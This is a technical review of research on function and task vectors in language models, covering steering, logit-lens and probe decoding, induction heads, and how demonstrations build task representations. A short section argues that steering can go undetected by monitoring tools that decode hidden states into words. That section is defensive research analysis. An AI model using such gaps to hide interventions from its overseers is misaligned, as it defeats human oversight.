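Todd and colleagues measured how a function vector changes each token's log-probability, and compared the tokens that increased most with the words the vector decodes to. I think these measurements are more informative than the rebuilding.

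| Query and vector | Biggest increases | Change in the vector's decoded words |
|---|---|---|
| South Africa, capitals | "Pret" +4.7, "Johannes" +4.2, "Dur" +4.0 | London +1.3, Moscow +1.1, Paris +1.0 |
| Syria, capitals | Damascus +4.9, "Tart" +4.2, Raqqa +4.1 | London +2.2, Moscow +2.1, Paris +2.1 |
| static, antonyms | evolving +4.0, flexible +3.8, dynamic +3.7 | counterpart +0.4, lesser −0.3 |

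The same vector made the beginning of "Pretoria" more likely for South Africa and "Damascus" more likely for Syria. If the logarithms are natural, "Pret" became about 110 times as likely, and "London" less than four times as likely. If the vector only encoded a fixed list of words, it would raise roughly the same words for every query, with "Moscow" and "Paris" near the top each time. So the layers after the insertion must determine which words to raise, by combining the vector with the model's information about the query.

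The word-list explanation is partly right, since London and Paris rise a little for both countries. The vector's effect is also less exact than its accuracy suggests. It raises Johannesburg, Durban, Raqqa and Aleppo almost as much as the capitals, as though the task were "name a city in this country" with a preference for the capital. The published examples cover only a few queries, so it is hard to know how typical this is.

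### What the argument from cycles proves

Todd and colleagues' other argument against simple offsets uses antonyms. An offset $v$ that turned "big" into "small" and "small" back into "big" would have to be zero. The same is true of longer cycles, such as the days of the week. If adding $v$ moved each day to the next, adding it seven times would return to the starting day, so $7v = 0$.

Function vectors handled such cycles in tasks that ask for the next or previous item in a sequence. Given "December" or "z" without a vector, GPT-J repeats the input. With the next-item vector, it answers "January" and "a", and with the previous-item vector, "November" and "y". The vectors also raised accuracy on both tasks in all three sizes of Llama 2.

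One could object that the algebra assumes an exact match. A model doesn't need $w + v$ to equal the vector for "small"; it only needs "small" to get the highest score. The argument survives this objection in a weaker form. Let $s(y \mid x)$ be the score that the model gives to answer $y$ for query $x$ without the vector, and suppose the vector just adds a fixed amount $b_y$ to the score of each word. To get both antonyms right, "small" must beat "big" on the query "big", and the reverse must hold on the query "small":

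$$s(\text{small} \mid \text{big}) + b_{\text{small}} > s(\text{big} \mid \text{big}) + b_{\text{big}}$$

$$s(\text{big} \mid \text{small}) + b_{\text{big}} > s(\text{small} \mid \text{small}) + b_{\text{small}}$$

Adding the two lines cancels every $b$:

$$s(\text{small} \mid \text{big}) + s(\text{big} \mid \text{small}) > s(\text{big} \mid \text{big}) + s(\text{small} \mid \text{small})$$

So fixed boosts can make a model swap the two words only if it already scores the opposite higher than a repetition, on average over the two queries.

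But a model may well have that preference. Suppose that, without any vector, the model scores "large" 4, "small" 3 and "big" 2 for the query "big", and "tiny" 4, "big" 3 and "small" 2 for the query "small". A vector that lowers "large" and "tiny" by two points then produces the right antonym in both directions. The vector contains no rule about opposites, because the model's ordinary processing of the query already ranks the antonym second. This is plausible, given how often GPT-J guesses antonyms with neither a vector nor demonstrations.

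The cyclic argument therefore shows that an offset alone cannot perform the task. The model could still produce several related words that the vector then filters. The word changes above are evidence against a filter that gives each word the same boost for every input, at least for capitals, because the vector raised different words for different countries.

### Where in the model the vector stops working

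A direct push towards answer words should work at any layer, since each layer passes the running sum on to the next. It would work best in the last layers, because nothing comes afterwards to disturb it.

Todd and colleagues varied the layer at which they added the vector. Zero-shot accuracy was highest when they added it in the early and middle layers, and it fell sharply about two thirds of the way through the model, to almost nothing in the last layers. The drop came around layers 20 to 25 of 40 in Llama 2 13B and after layer 48 of 80 in the 70B model. It was steepest in the 70B model, even though the vectors worked best there. For tasks that pick an item out of the prompt, the curve was flatter in GPT-J, but accuracy still tended to fall in the later layers of the Llama models.

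The vector probably needs the middle layers to act on it, and a late injection leaves too few of them. Hidden states also usually grow in norm as more layers add to them, so the same vector changes a late state by a smaller proportion. That might contribute to a gradual decline in the vector's effect, but it doesn't explain a sudden drop well.

#### Word arithmetic in the late layers

Some vectors do push the hidden state directly toward an answer. Merullo and colleagues found them in the outputs of GPT2-Medium's MLPs. When "Poland" changed to "Warsaw" at layer 19, they saved the vector that layer's MLP had added to the hidden state. They then gave the model a prompt that repeats "table mug free China", which doesn't hint at capital cities and would normally lead to "China". When they replaced the MLP outputs in layers 18 to 23 with the saved vector, the top word became "Beijing".

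Averaged over all countries, the intervention moved the right capital from about tenth place in the model's ranking to about third, and it put the capital first for 21.3% of countries. Similar vectors put the right word first for 53.5% of words in the uppercasing task and 7.8% of verbs in the past-tense task. The most common failure, for about 37% of the capitals, was that the intervention had little effect. Occasionally the model named the wrong city, such as Vienna for Armenia. In GPT-J, the same procedure had a strong effect on uppercasing but smaller effects on the other two tasks.

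| | Function vector | MLP vector of Merullo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Where it comes from | Average outputs of selected attention heads | Output of one MLP on a single prompt |
| Where it works | Early and middle layers | Late layers, with little or no effect in early ones |
| Relations | One-to-one and cyclic mappings, picking items from a list | One-to-one mappings only |

The two findings are more compatible than they first appear. Merullo and colleagues saw the answer replace the query word about two thirds of the way through the models they studied, roughly the depth at which function vectors stop working. Plausibly, the function vector has to be present before that point so that the MLPs can read it along with the query and write the offset from country to capital. This link is a guess, because no experiment here traces a function vector through to such an MLP output.

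Function vectors must be able to trigger something besides retrieval by MLPs, because they also work on tasks where the answer already appears in the prompt. On such tasks, Merullo and colleagues could disable many of the later MLPs with little loss of accuracy.

### Vectors that work where the logit lens finds nothing

If the later layers compute the answer, the logit lens might show it appearing there. *Steerable but Not Decodable* tests this on 12 tasks and six models, using Nadaf's mean-difference vectors. Nadaf applied the lens to every layer of the zero-shot runs, with no vector added. The lens passed if, at the best layer, the first token of the correct answer was among the top ten tokens for more than 10% of queries. The vector passed if its accuracy was above 10%.

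| | Vector works | Vector fails |
|---|---|---|
| Lens finds the answer | 58 | 3 |
| Lens doesn't find the answer | 10 | 1 |

He had expected the mismatches to be cases where the lens could read the answer but the vector couldn't produce it. There were only three of those, all on Mistral, and two come from the task of reversing a phrase's sentiment, for which he used a different measure. In the other ten, the vector produced answers that the lens couldn't read, on tasks that include capitals, first letters, colours, categories and synonyms. On the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, a vector added at layer 4 gave 88% of the capitals, while the lens had the answer in its top ten for at most 5.6% of queries, reached at the last layer.

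That comparison makes the vector look better than it is. The 88% is for the best of the eight prompt templates, and the average over all eight was 66.5%. Categories on the same model count as a success only because the best template reached 40%. The average was 8.5%, below the threshold. Nadaf also writes that steering did at least as well as the lens in all 72 cases, but his figures contradict this. On base Mistral, the lens found all the English-to-Spanish answers, while the vector produced 92% of them.

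More importantly, the lens readings came from runs without the vector. Llama gets 8% of the capitals right in those runs, so it isn't surprising that no layer shows the capital. Still, the ten cases show that a vector can bring out an answer that the run without it shows little sign of, which is a good argument against the idea that the vector merely boosts an answer already near the top.

#### Two stronger decoders

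A low reading from the lens could also mean that a hidden state contains the answer in a form that the final layer can't decode. Nadaf tried to correct for this with a tuned lens, which adjusts each layer's hidden state before decoding it. His version rescales and shifts each entry of the state and is trained to predict the final hidden state. It brought only one of 14 cases above the threshold, first letters on instruction-tuned Llama, which rose from 4.7% to 12.8%. (The main analysis has ten cases, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.) The test is weak because this lens can't rotate a state, and because it was trained to predict the final state of the same unaided runs, which usually don't end in the right answer.

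The second check was a probe, a small neural network trained to predict the answer from the unaided hidden state and tested on inputs it hadn't seen. Probes can score well by learning which answers are common, so Nadaf also trained a control for each probe, with the answers randomly reassigned to inputs, and required the real probe to beat it by at least five points.

| Case | Logit lens | Probe | Control probe |
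|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals, Llama base | 5.6% | 39.6% | 12.5% |
| Categories, Llama base | 2.3% | 44.1% | 18.4% |
| First letter, Llama instruction-tuned | 4.7% | 49.3% | 30.9% |
| First letter, Gemma instruction-tuned | 8.1% | 91.2% | 34.6% |
| Capitals, Mistral instruction-tuned | 5.6% | 11.8% | 0.7% |
| First letter, Llama base | 0.0% | 33.1% | 30.9% |
| Colour, Llama base | 2.4% | 82.4% | 88.2% |
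| Colour, Gemma instruction-tuned | 5.9% | 88.2% | 93.4% |
| Colour, Mistral instruction-tuned | 7.1% | 88.2% | 98.5% |
| Synonym, Mistral instruction-tuned | 9.1% | 4.9% | 4.2% |

In the first five cases, the hidden state contained information about the answer that the lens did not detect. Nadaf says that no decoder he tried could find this information in the other five, and he treats those cases as the strongest form of his claim.

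I don't think these five results can support that conclusion. Three come from the colour task, which has only about eight possible answers. With so few answers, almost any probe gets the right one into its top ten, so the real probe can't score meaningfully higher than the control, and the test can't detect colour information even if it is there. The synonym result is doubtful because, on tasks where almost every input has its own answer, the probe is tested on words that weren't in its training data, and it does badly even when the answer is clearly present. For past tenses on base Mistral, for example, the lens scores 100% and the probe scores zero. Of the five, only first letters on base Llama was a fair test in which the probe found almost nothing.

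### Does the vector leave a trace in Mistral but not in Llama?

Nadaf then applied the lens to runs with the vector. On instruction-tuned Mistral, the lens reading for object colours rose from 1.2% without the vector to 91.8% with it, and the reading for antonyms rose by 100 percentage points. On Llama and Gemma, the vectors for the hard-to-decode tasks barely showed up in the lens readings. With the capitals vector in base Llama, the reading stayed at or below 7.8% at every layer and in every template.

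One suggestion is that the vector works through two mechanisms, depending on the model. In Mistral, it may add information about the answer to the hidden state in a form the final layer can decode. In Llama and Gemma, it may change how later attention heads and MLPs process the prompt, without any visible answer along the way.

The Llama figure is odd, though. At the last layer, the logit lens gives the model's own prediction of the next token, so the reading should be high if the vector makes Llama name most capitals. The likeliest explanation is that the two measures count different things. Nadaf's accuracy score counts the capital anywhere in a short output, while the lens reading covers only the capital's first token in the first position. If Llama writes a line break or "the city of" before the capital, the answer would count as correct but the lens reading would be low. A different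 spelling of the token, such as one without the leading space, could also lower the reading.

The split between families is also less clear than the headline result suggests. Nadaf found that the largest rise in the lens reading for each task correlated with the vector's accuracy on that task at 0.84 on base Llama and 0.82 on instruction-tuned Llama, close to the 0.88 on instruction-tuned Mistral. So in Llama too, the vectors that work best tend to raise the lens reading most. On instruction-tuned Mistral, however, the reading for the capitals task rose by only 7.8 points. Nadaf acknowledges that the difference is a tendency across tasks and that a single family may use both mechanisms.

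The timing results are more solid. The best layer for inserting a vector usually came before the first layer where the lens could decode the answer, by a median of 12 layers and at most 26. We would expect this gap if the vector starts a computation that takes many layers to finish.

#### Decoding the vectors themselves

Nadaf also decoded his vectors directly, as Todd and colleagues had done, but the results were much less readable. Even for past tenses and plurals, where accuracy exceeded 90%, the top tokens included fragments such as "deo" and "aday". On average, between 0.3% and 3.5% of the top 50 tokens were correct outputs for the task, depending on the model. The first-letter vector was a partial exception because it decoded mostly to single characters, though not the right ones.

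Nadaf presents this as a replication, but in the earlier study GPT-J's plural vector decoded to plural nouns. The two studies use different models and kinds of vector, and Nadaf's vectors often come from early layers. His measure is also stricter, because he counts a plural noun as a miss if it isn't an answer in his dataset. Both studies found that a vector can work well even when it decodes badly.

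### What this means for monitoring

The results above give several reasons not to rely only on decoding a model's hidden states into words to tell whether it is being steered or what task it is about to carry out. The answer may become readable only a few layers before the end, long after the vector has taken effect. The vector itself may decode to gibberish even though it works, as with French, or to the right words even though it does nothing, as with sentiment.

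Nadaf concludes that monitoring tools based on the vocabulary may miss such interventions entirely, and he recommends testing how a vector changes the model's behaviour. That recommendation is sound, but his stronger claim that steering is invisible depends on measurements with the problems described above, all from models with seven to nine billion weights. In his probing experiments, a decoder trained on the specific task recovered information that the lens had missed. This suggests that probes are more useful in some cases, though they require knowing in advance which task to look for.

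### Adding and subtracting tasks

If function vectors represent tasks, it might be possible to do arithmetic with them. Todd and colleagues tried this with lists. Given "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France", the task First-Copy asks for "Italy", Last-Copy for "France", First-Capital for "Rome" and Last-Capital for "Paris". They built the fourth vector from the other three:

$$v^*_{\text{Last-Capital}} = v_{\text{Last-Copy}} + v_{\text{First-Capital}} - v_{\text{First-Copy}}$$

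This could work if each vector is a sum of two parts, one for the position in the list and one for what to do with the item. Subtracting First-Copy from Last-Copy would then cancel the copying parts and leave the difference between "last" and "first". Adding that difference to First-Capital would replace "first" with "last" and keep "capital".

They did the same for the seven other list tasks from their unfiltered test. The table sets the zero-shot accuracy of each composed vector beside that of the vector extracted from demonstrations of the whole task:

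| Task on the last item | GPT-J, extracted | GPT-J, composed | Llama 2 13B, extracted | Llama 2 13B, composed | Llama 2 70B, extracted | Llama 2 70B, composed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| Capitalize | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Capitalize first letter | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Country to capital | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.37 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
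| English to French | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Present to past | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Product to company | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Singular to plural | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The most striking result is GPT-J's on naming the capital of the last country. The composed vector scored 0.60, four times as high as the extracted one and nearly twice as high as ten demonstrations in the prompt (0.32). GPT-J evidently struggles to infer this task from examples. The three simpler tasks are probably easier to infer, and the composed vector benefits from that. It also beat the demonstrations on capitalizing first letters (0.95 against 0.75) and on naming a product's company (0.41 against 0.35).

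Composition failed on other tasks. The composed antonym vector scored only 0.07 on GPT-J, but ten demonstrations gave no more than 0.25, so the model's weakness at the task is enough to explain the failure. Weakness is a less convincing explanation for French, because GPT-J translated 45% of the last items with demonstrations and only 6% with the composed vector. No model got above 17% with a composed French vector.

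Adding vectors in this way is consistent with the finding that they trigger nonlinear computations, because the addition combines tasks and the later layers still have to carry out the task the sum represents. Todd and colleagues suggest that selecting a word from the prompt and transforming it are separate processes with separate triggers, which would make them easy to combine. If so, however, the capitals task should compose about equally well in different models. Instead, the composed capitals vector scored about half as much as the extracted one on Llama 2 13B, but higher than the extracted one on GPT-J.

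## How does the model form the vector while it reads the examples?

In "big: small, hot: cold, early: late, fast:", the model can't combine "big" and "small" until it reaches "small", because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The demonstration outputs ("small", "cold" and "late") are therefore the natural place for function-vector heads to read the task from, and Todd and colleagues found that GPT-J's function-vector heads do attend mostly to them.

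An induction head at the final colon would attend to the same tokens, since "small", "cold" and "late" each followed an earlier colon, but it would only copy them. Because of this overlap, researchers could easily attribute the effects of one kind of head to the other.

### Induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt compared the two kinds of attention head. They tested 12 models: seven sizes of Pythia, from 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, four sizes of GPT-2, and Llama 2 7B.

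They found the function-vector heads by patching, as Todd and colleagues did. To find the induction heads, they gave each model 50 random tokens followed by the same 50 tokens again. Write $r_i$ for the $i$-th token of the first copy and $r'_i$ for its repetition. A perfect induction head at $r'_i$ puts all its attention on $r_{i+1}$, so the induction score of head $a$ is

$$S_I(a) = \sum_{i=1}^{50} \alpha_a(r'_i \to r_{i+1})$$

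where $\alpha_a$ is the attention weight. Yin and Steinhardt averaged this over 1,000 random sequences and rescaled it to lie between 0 and 1. The sequences are meaningless, so a head can only score well by using the repetition.

They then took the top 2% of heads on each score. In seven of the 12 models, the two sets shared no heads, and in the other five they shared 5% to 15%. The function-vector heads were slightly deeper in the models on average.

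Function-vector heads and induction heads are separate sets, but each kind behaves a little like the other. In most models, a typical function-vector head ranks around the 90th to 95th percentile on the induction score, and a typical induction head ranks about as high on the function-vector score.

#### Removing one kind at a time

Yin and Steinhardt disabled heads much as Wang and colleagues did, by replacing each head's output with its average over prompts from all the tasks (*mean ablation*). They disabled 1% to 20% of the heads, in order of score, and compared the damage with that from disabling random heads.

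One study scored heads on 26 tasks and measured accuracy on 19 others, so that function-vector heads weren't tested on the tasks used to identify them. Each prompt had ten demonstrations. Disabling function-vector heads hurt accuracy more than disabling induction heads, especially in larger models. But disabling induction heads also hurt accuracy more than disabling random heads, and the two curves converged as more heads were disabled.

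The two sets share more heads as they grow, which makes that convergence hard to interpret. The second round of experiments therefore disabled induction heads but spared the top 2% of function-vector heads, and vice versa. In models with more than a billion weights, disabling induction heads then did about as much damage as disabling random heads, while disabling function-vector heads still did a lot of damage. In the smallest model, with 70 million weights, disabling either kind had a similar effect.

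The comparison somewhat favours the function-vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt chose these heads for their effect on answers to few-shot prompts, then measured the effect of removing them on the same kind of prompt. They chose the induction heads for where those heads attend in random text. Using separate tasks to choose and test the heads rules out overfitting to particular tasks, but function-vector heads would have an advantage on any test of this type. The result is still strong evidence that large models can do without most of their induction heads on these tasks, because sparing only 2% of heads was enough to protect accuracy.

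#### Why earlier studies pointed to induction heads

Olsson and colleagues, whose 2022 work made induction heads the leading explanation, used a different measure of in-context learning. They compared how well a model predicts the 500th token of a text with how well it predicts the 50th. With the sign set so that higher is better, the measure is

$$\Delta = \mathrm{loss}_{50} - \mathrm{loss}_{500}$$

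where the loss is lower when the prediction is better. Yin and Steinhardt call this the token-loss difference, and they measured it on 10,000 texts. In models above 345 million weights, disabling induction heads affected it more than disabling function-vector heads, although the gap narrowed as models grew. This is the reverse of the result for few-shot accuracy.

The reversal makes sense if much of the benefit of a long text comes from repetition. By the 500th token, names and phrases have often appeared before, and a head that copies what followed them last time will help predict the text. It will help much less in predicting the capital of a country that the prompt hasn't mentioned.

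The choice of measure can't fully explain the disagreement, because some earlier studies, including one by Crosbie and Shutova in 2024, found that removing induction heads hurts few-shot accuracy. Yin and Steinhardt found this too, but not when they left the function-vector heads in place, so they attribute the earlier results to heads that score highly as both induction heads and function-vector heads. They also note that some of the influential studies used very small models, where induction heads matter more. Olsson and colleagues' claim about induction heads may therefore be right for the token-loss difference but mostly wrong for tasks like antonyms.

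### How the heads change during training

The developers of Pythia published copies of each model from many points in its training. Yin and Steinhardt examined eight of these copies for each of the seven model sizes to see when induction heads and function-vector heads appear. Induction heads emerged around step 1,000 of 143,000. Their scores rose sharply, then levelled off or fell slightly. Function-vector heads appeared around step 16,000, and their scores kept rising until the end of training.

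Early in training, many of the heads that became strong function-vector heads had induction scores as high as those of the eventual induction heads. Their induction scores then fell as their function-vector scores rose. No head that ended up as an induction head had a high function-vector score earlier in training.

Few-shot accuracy began to improve at about training step 1,000, around when the induction heads emerged and well before the function-vector heads did. Induction heads may therefore contribute more to few-shot learning early in training than ablations of finished models suggest.

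Yin and Steinhardt offer two explanations for why some function-vector heads lose their high induction scores during training. They favour the first, in which induction is a simple mechanism that helps a model learn the harder function-vector mechanism, and some heads switch once the harder one works better. In the second, these heads do both jobs, and their induction scores fall only because they divide their attention among more purposes. The second explanation fits poorly with the ablations, since removing function-vector heads with low induction scores does a lot of damage. But the first doesn't account for function-vector heads that never had high induction scores.

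Neither explanation has had a causal test. Yin and Steinhardt suggest training a model while suppressing its induction heads to see whether function-vector heads still develop. The timing is also approximate because there are only eight copies of each model.

### What each demonstration contributes

The original method averages over many prompts to get a function vector, so it doesn't show how a single prompt produces one. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, from Saarland University, instead sums the outputs of the function-vector heads at the last token of one prompt. The experiments use three sizes of Gemma 2 and three small Llama 3 models, with three, five or ten demonstrations.

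To isolate demonstration $i$, the researchers blocked the last token's attention to everything except that demonstration and the query, and recorded the resulting vector $v_i$. They then tried to rebuild the full vector as a weighted sum:

$$v_{\mathrm{FV}} \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i v_i$$

They fitted one set of weights $w_i$ to a whole batch of prompts, so each weight belongs to a position in the prompt rather than to a particular word pair. On Gemma 2 2B, the rebuilt vectors had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925 with the real ones. When added to zero-shot prompts, the rebuilt vectors also restored most of the accuracy that the real ones did.

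This is less surprising than it looks. An attention head's output is a weighted average of what it reads, so with fixed attention weights the contributions would add up. But blocking some demonstrations changes how the head divides its attention among the rest, which could have made the fit poor.

The researchers also rebuilt each vector from the parts of other prompts for the same task. The similarity often stayed around 0.80 to 0.85, so a good deal of the fit comes from what all demonstrations of a task share. When they scrambled the directions of the parts, the similarity fell to almost zero.

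#### Some demonstrations are more informative than others

A demonstration can fit more than one task. In a past-tense prompt, "let: let" could also be an example of copying, while "make: made" could not. The Saarland researchers built prompts that mix ambiguous and unambiguous demonstrations, using tasks that involve past tense, translation, capitalization and Chinese characters. An English-to-French prompt might contain "menu: menu" along with "soldier: soldat".

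Researchers also compared an ordinary run with one in which the demonstrations couldn't attend to each other. These are the fitted weights for Gemma 2 2B with five demonstrations. In the ambiguous past-tense prompts, only the second and fourth demonstrations clearly show the task.

| Task | Can demonstrations read each other? | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | No | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
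| Country to capital | Yes | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| Past tense, ambiguous | No | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Past tense, ambiguous | Yes | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.07 | 0.50 | −0.01 |

When attention between demonstrations is blocked, later ones generally get larger weights. With that attention allowed, the two informative past-tense demonstrations get the largest weights, and the last one, which is ambiguous, gets almost none. In the capitals task, weight also shifts to the second demonstration. This shift is harder to explain because none of the pairs in that task is ambiguous.

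The heads' attention shifts in a similar way. In one prompt setup, three of the ten past-tense demonstrations were unambiguous. Those three received 32% of the heads' attention to demonstrations when the demonstrations were isolated from each other, and 61% in the ordinary run.

#### Attention or content?

Reading earlier demonstrations could improve the vector by changing how much attention each demonstration gets or what the heads copy from it. A head sets its attention by comparing a *query vector* from the last token (not the query that ends the prompt) with a *key vector* from each earlier token. It then copies a *value vector* from each token in proportion to how well its key vector matches the query vector.

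The researchers mixed the two runs. They took the query and key vectors from either the ordinary run or the isolated one, and independently did the same with the value vectors. Let $F(q, u)$ be the accuracy of the resulting function vector, where $q$ is 1 if the query and key vectors come from the ordinary run and 0 if they don't, and $u$ is the same for the value vectors. The contribution of attention is the average gain from switching $q$ on, with $u$ off and with $u$ on:

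$$\phi_{QK} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[F(1,0) - F(0,0)\right] + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[F(1,1) - F(0,1)\right]$$

As an invented example, let $F(0,0) = 0.40$, $F(1,0) = 0.60$, $F(0,1) = 0.45$ and $F(1,1) = 0.70$. The total gain is 0.30. Attention contributes half of 0.20 plus half of 0.25, or 0.225, and the value vectors contribute the other 0.075.

The researchers tested 180 combinations of model, ambiguous task and prompt arrangement. Attention added at least five points of accuracy in 146 of them, and the value vectors did so in 56. In only three combinations did the value vectors add that much when attention did not. On ordinary tasks, neither added five points in 48 of 90 combinations. Sharing information between demonstrations therefore helps mainly by directing attention to the informative ones, and often helps little when every demonstration is clear.

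This differs from the best-known theoretical models of in-context learning. For linear regression, the simplest version of implicit gradient descent predicts

$$\hat y_{n+1} = \eta \sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i \, x_i^\top x_{n+1}$$

where $\eta$ is a step size, so a demonstration counts more if its input $x_i$ resembles the query $x_{n+1}$. The function-vector heads gave more weight to demonstrations that identify the task. In most of the ambiguous tasks, swapping in a different query reduced the total attention to demonstrations but kept the preference for informative ones, whereas replacing the demonstrations with those of an unrelated task upset it. Capitalization was the exception, with the query playing the larger part. All of these tasks are short mappings with a single-token prediction, so the findings may not extend to longer reasoning.

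### When the vector appears

*Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* finds that the task vector improves with more demonstrations, but that a usable one isn't present throughout the prompt. This is evidence against the model steadily refining its representation of the task as it reads.

The prompts have the form "Q: true A: false", with a line for each question and answer. The DeepMind researchers took the hidden state at each of the layout tokens ("Q", the colon after it, the line break, "A" and the colon after that) and put it into the same position of a zero-shot prompt, using the best layer they found for each token. Only the state at the colon just before the answer restored the task reliably. The others had almost no effect on most tasks, whether the prompt had one demonstration or 32.

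A few tasks, such as choosing the first of five words, were partial exceptions. In these tasks, the first token of the answer sometimes matches the first token of the input, so these cases may not involve a real task vector.

A linear classifier trained on the hidden states could nevertheless detect the task at almost every token. Once the model had read one full demonstration, the classifier could identify almost perfectly which of the 14 tasks the prompt showed. Accuracy stayed high for nine list tasks that use the same words, so the classifier wasn't relying on vocabulary alone.

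So a probe can read the task from a token whose state doesn't make the model perform it. Still, the information a probe reads overlaps with the information that makes the model perform the task. A classifier trained on the other layout tokens also recognized the task at the final colon, perfectly for most tasks and about 75% to 80% of the time for the list tasks. Moving the state from the colon after "Q" to the colon after "A" also partly restored performance on some tasks.

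When one output contains several different answers, the vectors for the later answers form later. If the prompt asks for an antonym and then a company, separated by a comma, the vector for the company forms at the comma. Putting the comma's state into the matching comma of a zero-shot prompt gave the right next answer between 20% and 46% of the time, depending on the model, compared with less than 1% for the state from the colon.

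The DeepMind researchers suggest that models avoid using capacity on a task until they need to. The timing would also follow from how the function-vector heads work, since they gather information at the token where the model has to predict an answer. The researchers repeated the test with function vectors on Qwen3 and found the same pattern. On Gemma 3 they couldn't get function vectors to work on zero-shot prompts, so the evidence there comes only from task vectors.

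### Recognising a task and learning a new one

Demonstrations can help a model by showing which familiar task the prompt is about or by teaching it a new rule. For classification, Pan and colleagues (2023) called the first *task recognition*, in which the model identifies the possible labels, and the second *task learning*, in which it learns which label goes with which text. They separated the two by changing the labels in the prompt.

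Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, looked for the attention heads that perform task recognition and those that perform task learning. They used six models and seven classification datasets, with eight demonstrations in each prompt. Most of their results are from Llama 3 8B.

Their scores depend on the output matrix $W_U$ that the logit lens also uses. In it, the rows for the possible labels, such as "positive" and "negative", span a small subspace of the hidden state. A head's recognition score is the length of the part of its output $a$ that lies in this subspace:

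$$\mathrm{TR}(a) = \lVert \mathrm{Proj}\, a \rVert$$

Its learning score measures how far that part points towards the correct label $y^*$ and away from the wrong labels $y'$:

$$\mathrm{TL}(a) = \frac{\mathrm{mean}_{y'}\left[a \cdot (W_U^{y^*} - W_U^{y'})\right]}{\mathrm{TR}(a)}$$

In an invented example, the rows for the two labels are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the first label is correct. A head that writes (2, 2, 1) has a recognition score of 2.83 but a learning score of 0, because it raises both labels equally. A head that writes (0.3, −0.3, 2) has a recognition score of 0.42 but a learning score of 1.41, the highest possible here. Because the learning score ignores the size of the output, a head can rank at the top even if it barely affects the answer.

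The top recognition heads attend much more than other heads to the labels in the demonstrations, while the learning heads attend mostly to the query. The recognition heads are also largely the same across datasets, but the learning heads vary.

Yang and colleagues disabled the top 3% of each kind of head. Without the recognition heads, the share of answers that were valid labels fell from nearly 100% to about 20%, and accuracy collapsed too. Without the learning heads, accuracy fell by about 30%, but most answers were still valid labels.

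They then scrambled the letters of the demonstration texts, which left no rule to learn. Disabling the learning heads made little difference on these prompts, but disabling the recognition heads still hurt performance badly. When they replaced the labels with arbitrary ones such as "0" and "1", disabling the recognition heads mattered much less. They present this as evidence that the two functions are independent, but it also suggests that the recognition heads are tied to particular label words, because heads that picked up whatever labels the prompt used should have mattered for "0" and "1" as well.

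#### Which job does the vector do?

Yang and colleagues also summed each kind of head's outputs into a vector and added it to zero-shot prompts. The recognition heads' vector raised classification accuracy to about the level reached with demonstrations, while the learning heads' vector raised it much less. For writing short positive or negative film reviews, the learning heads' vector worked better, according to ratings by another language model. A vector that represents the possible labels evidently helps a lot with choosing between two labels but little with writing a whole sentence.

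Yang and colleagues conclude that task vectors and induction heads both work mainly through recognition. For induction heads, this seems to conflict with the ablations in the 12 models, because disabling the top induction heads in Llama 3 8B greatly reduced its accuracy. Yang and colleagues also cite Yin and Steinhardt as finding a strong overlap between induction heads and function-vector heads, but the overlap was small and only the scores were correlated.

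Two differences could explain the conflicting results. Yang and colleagues didn't spare the heads that also rank high on recognition, and sparing them changed the result for Yin and Steinhardt. Also, in classification the right answer usually appears in the prompt as a demonstration's label, so copying helps in a way it doesn't for capitals or antonyms. Running Yang and colleagues' classification tasks with Yin and Steinhardt's control would help settle the question.

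### Task vectors in small models trained from scratch

A pretrained model has seen antonyms and capitals many times, so its task vectors may only point to tasks it already knows. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* removes this possibility by training small transformers only on invented tasks. In the main task, each prompt has its own six hidden coefficients $w$, and the model sees pairs of an input $x_i$ and an output $y_i = w^\top x_i$, then has to predict the output for a new input. The paper trains a model with three layers and four heads per layer on 76.8 million such prompts.

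The researchers took the hidden state at one of the outputs and inserted it into a prompt that had only a placeholder token and a new input. The mean squared error was about 0.25, compared with about 1.2 for a model with no information about the task, so the vector carried much of the information about $w$ that the model needed. The error was somewhat lower with the demonstrations themselves. The coefficients come from six overlapping clusters, so some of the information in the vector may only identify the cluster.

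The attention pattern in the second layer matches the one in large models. Each new input attends mainly to the output just before it, and each output attends to itself and the previous output, which lets the model update its estimate as it reads. States for different tasks begin to form separate groups after the second layer.

The vectors emerged only when each output directly followed its input. With an arrow token between them, as in Hendel and colleagues' prompts, the researchers found no sign of a task vector. They suggest that a pretrained model has learned what an arrow means and uses it as a place to summarize the task, while a model trained on bare numbers has learned no such meaning for it.

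Larger models didn't form better vectors. The vectors were clearest in models with three to five layers and on problems with four to seven coefficients. Within the prompt, they were clearest at about the point where extra demonstrations stopped helping, and afterwards the information spread out. With eight layers, the ordinary model still learned from demonstrations, but inserting its vector gave almost random predictions. The researchers think a deeper model may be able to solve the regression again for each prediction, so it would have little need to store the coefficients in one place.

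## Which tasks does a single vector fail to carry?

A vector can fail to restore a task because the model cannot do the task at all, because the extraction used the wrong layer, heads or strength, or because the model never represents the whole task in one vector.

If a model has low accuracy on a task even with demonstrations, as Llama-3.1-8B does on hypernyms, the model can't do the task. If a vector fails but another single vector works on the same model and task, the extraction was bad. For example, a composed vector worked in GPT-J for naming the capital of the last country in a list.

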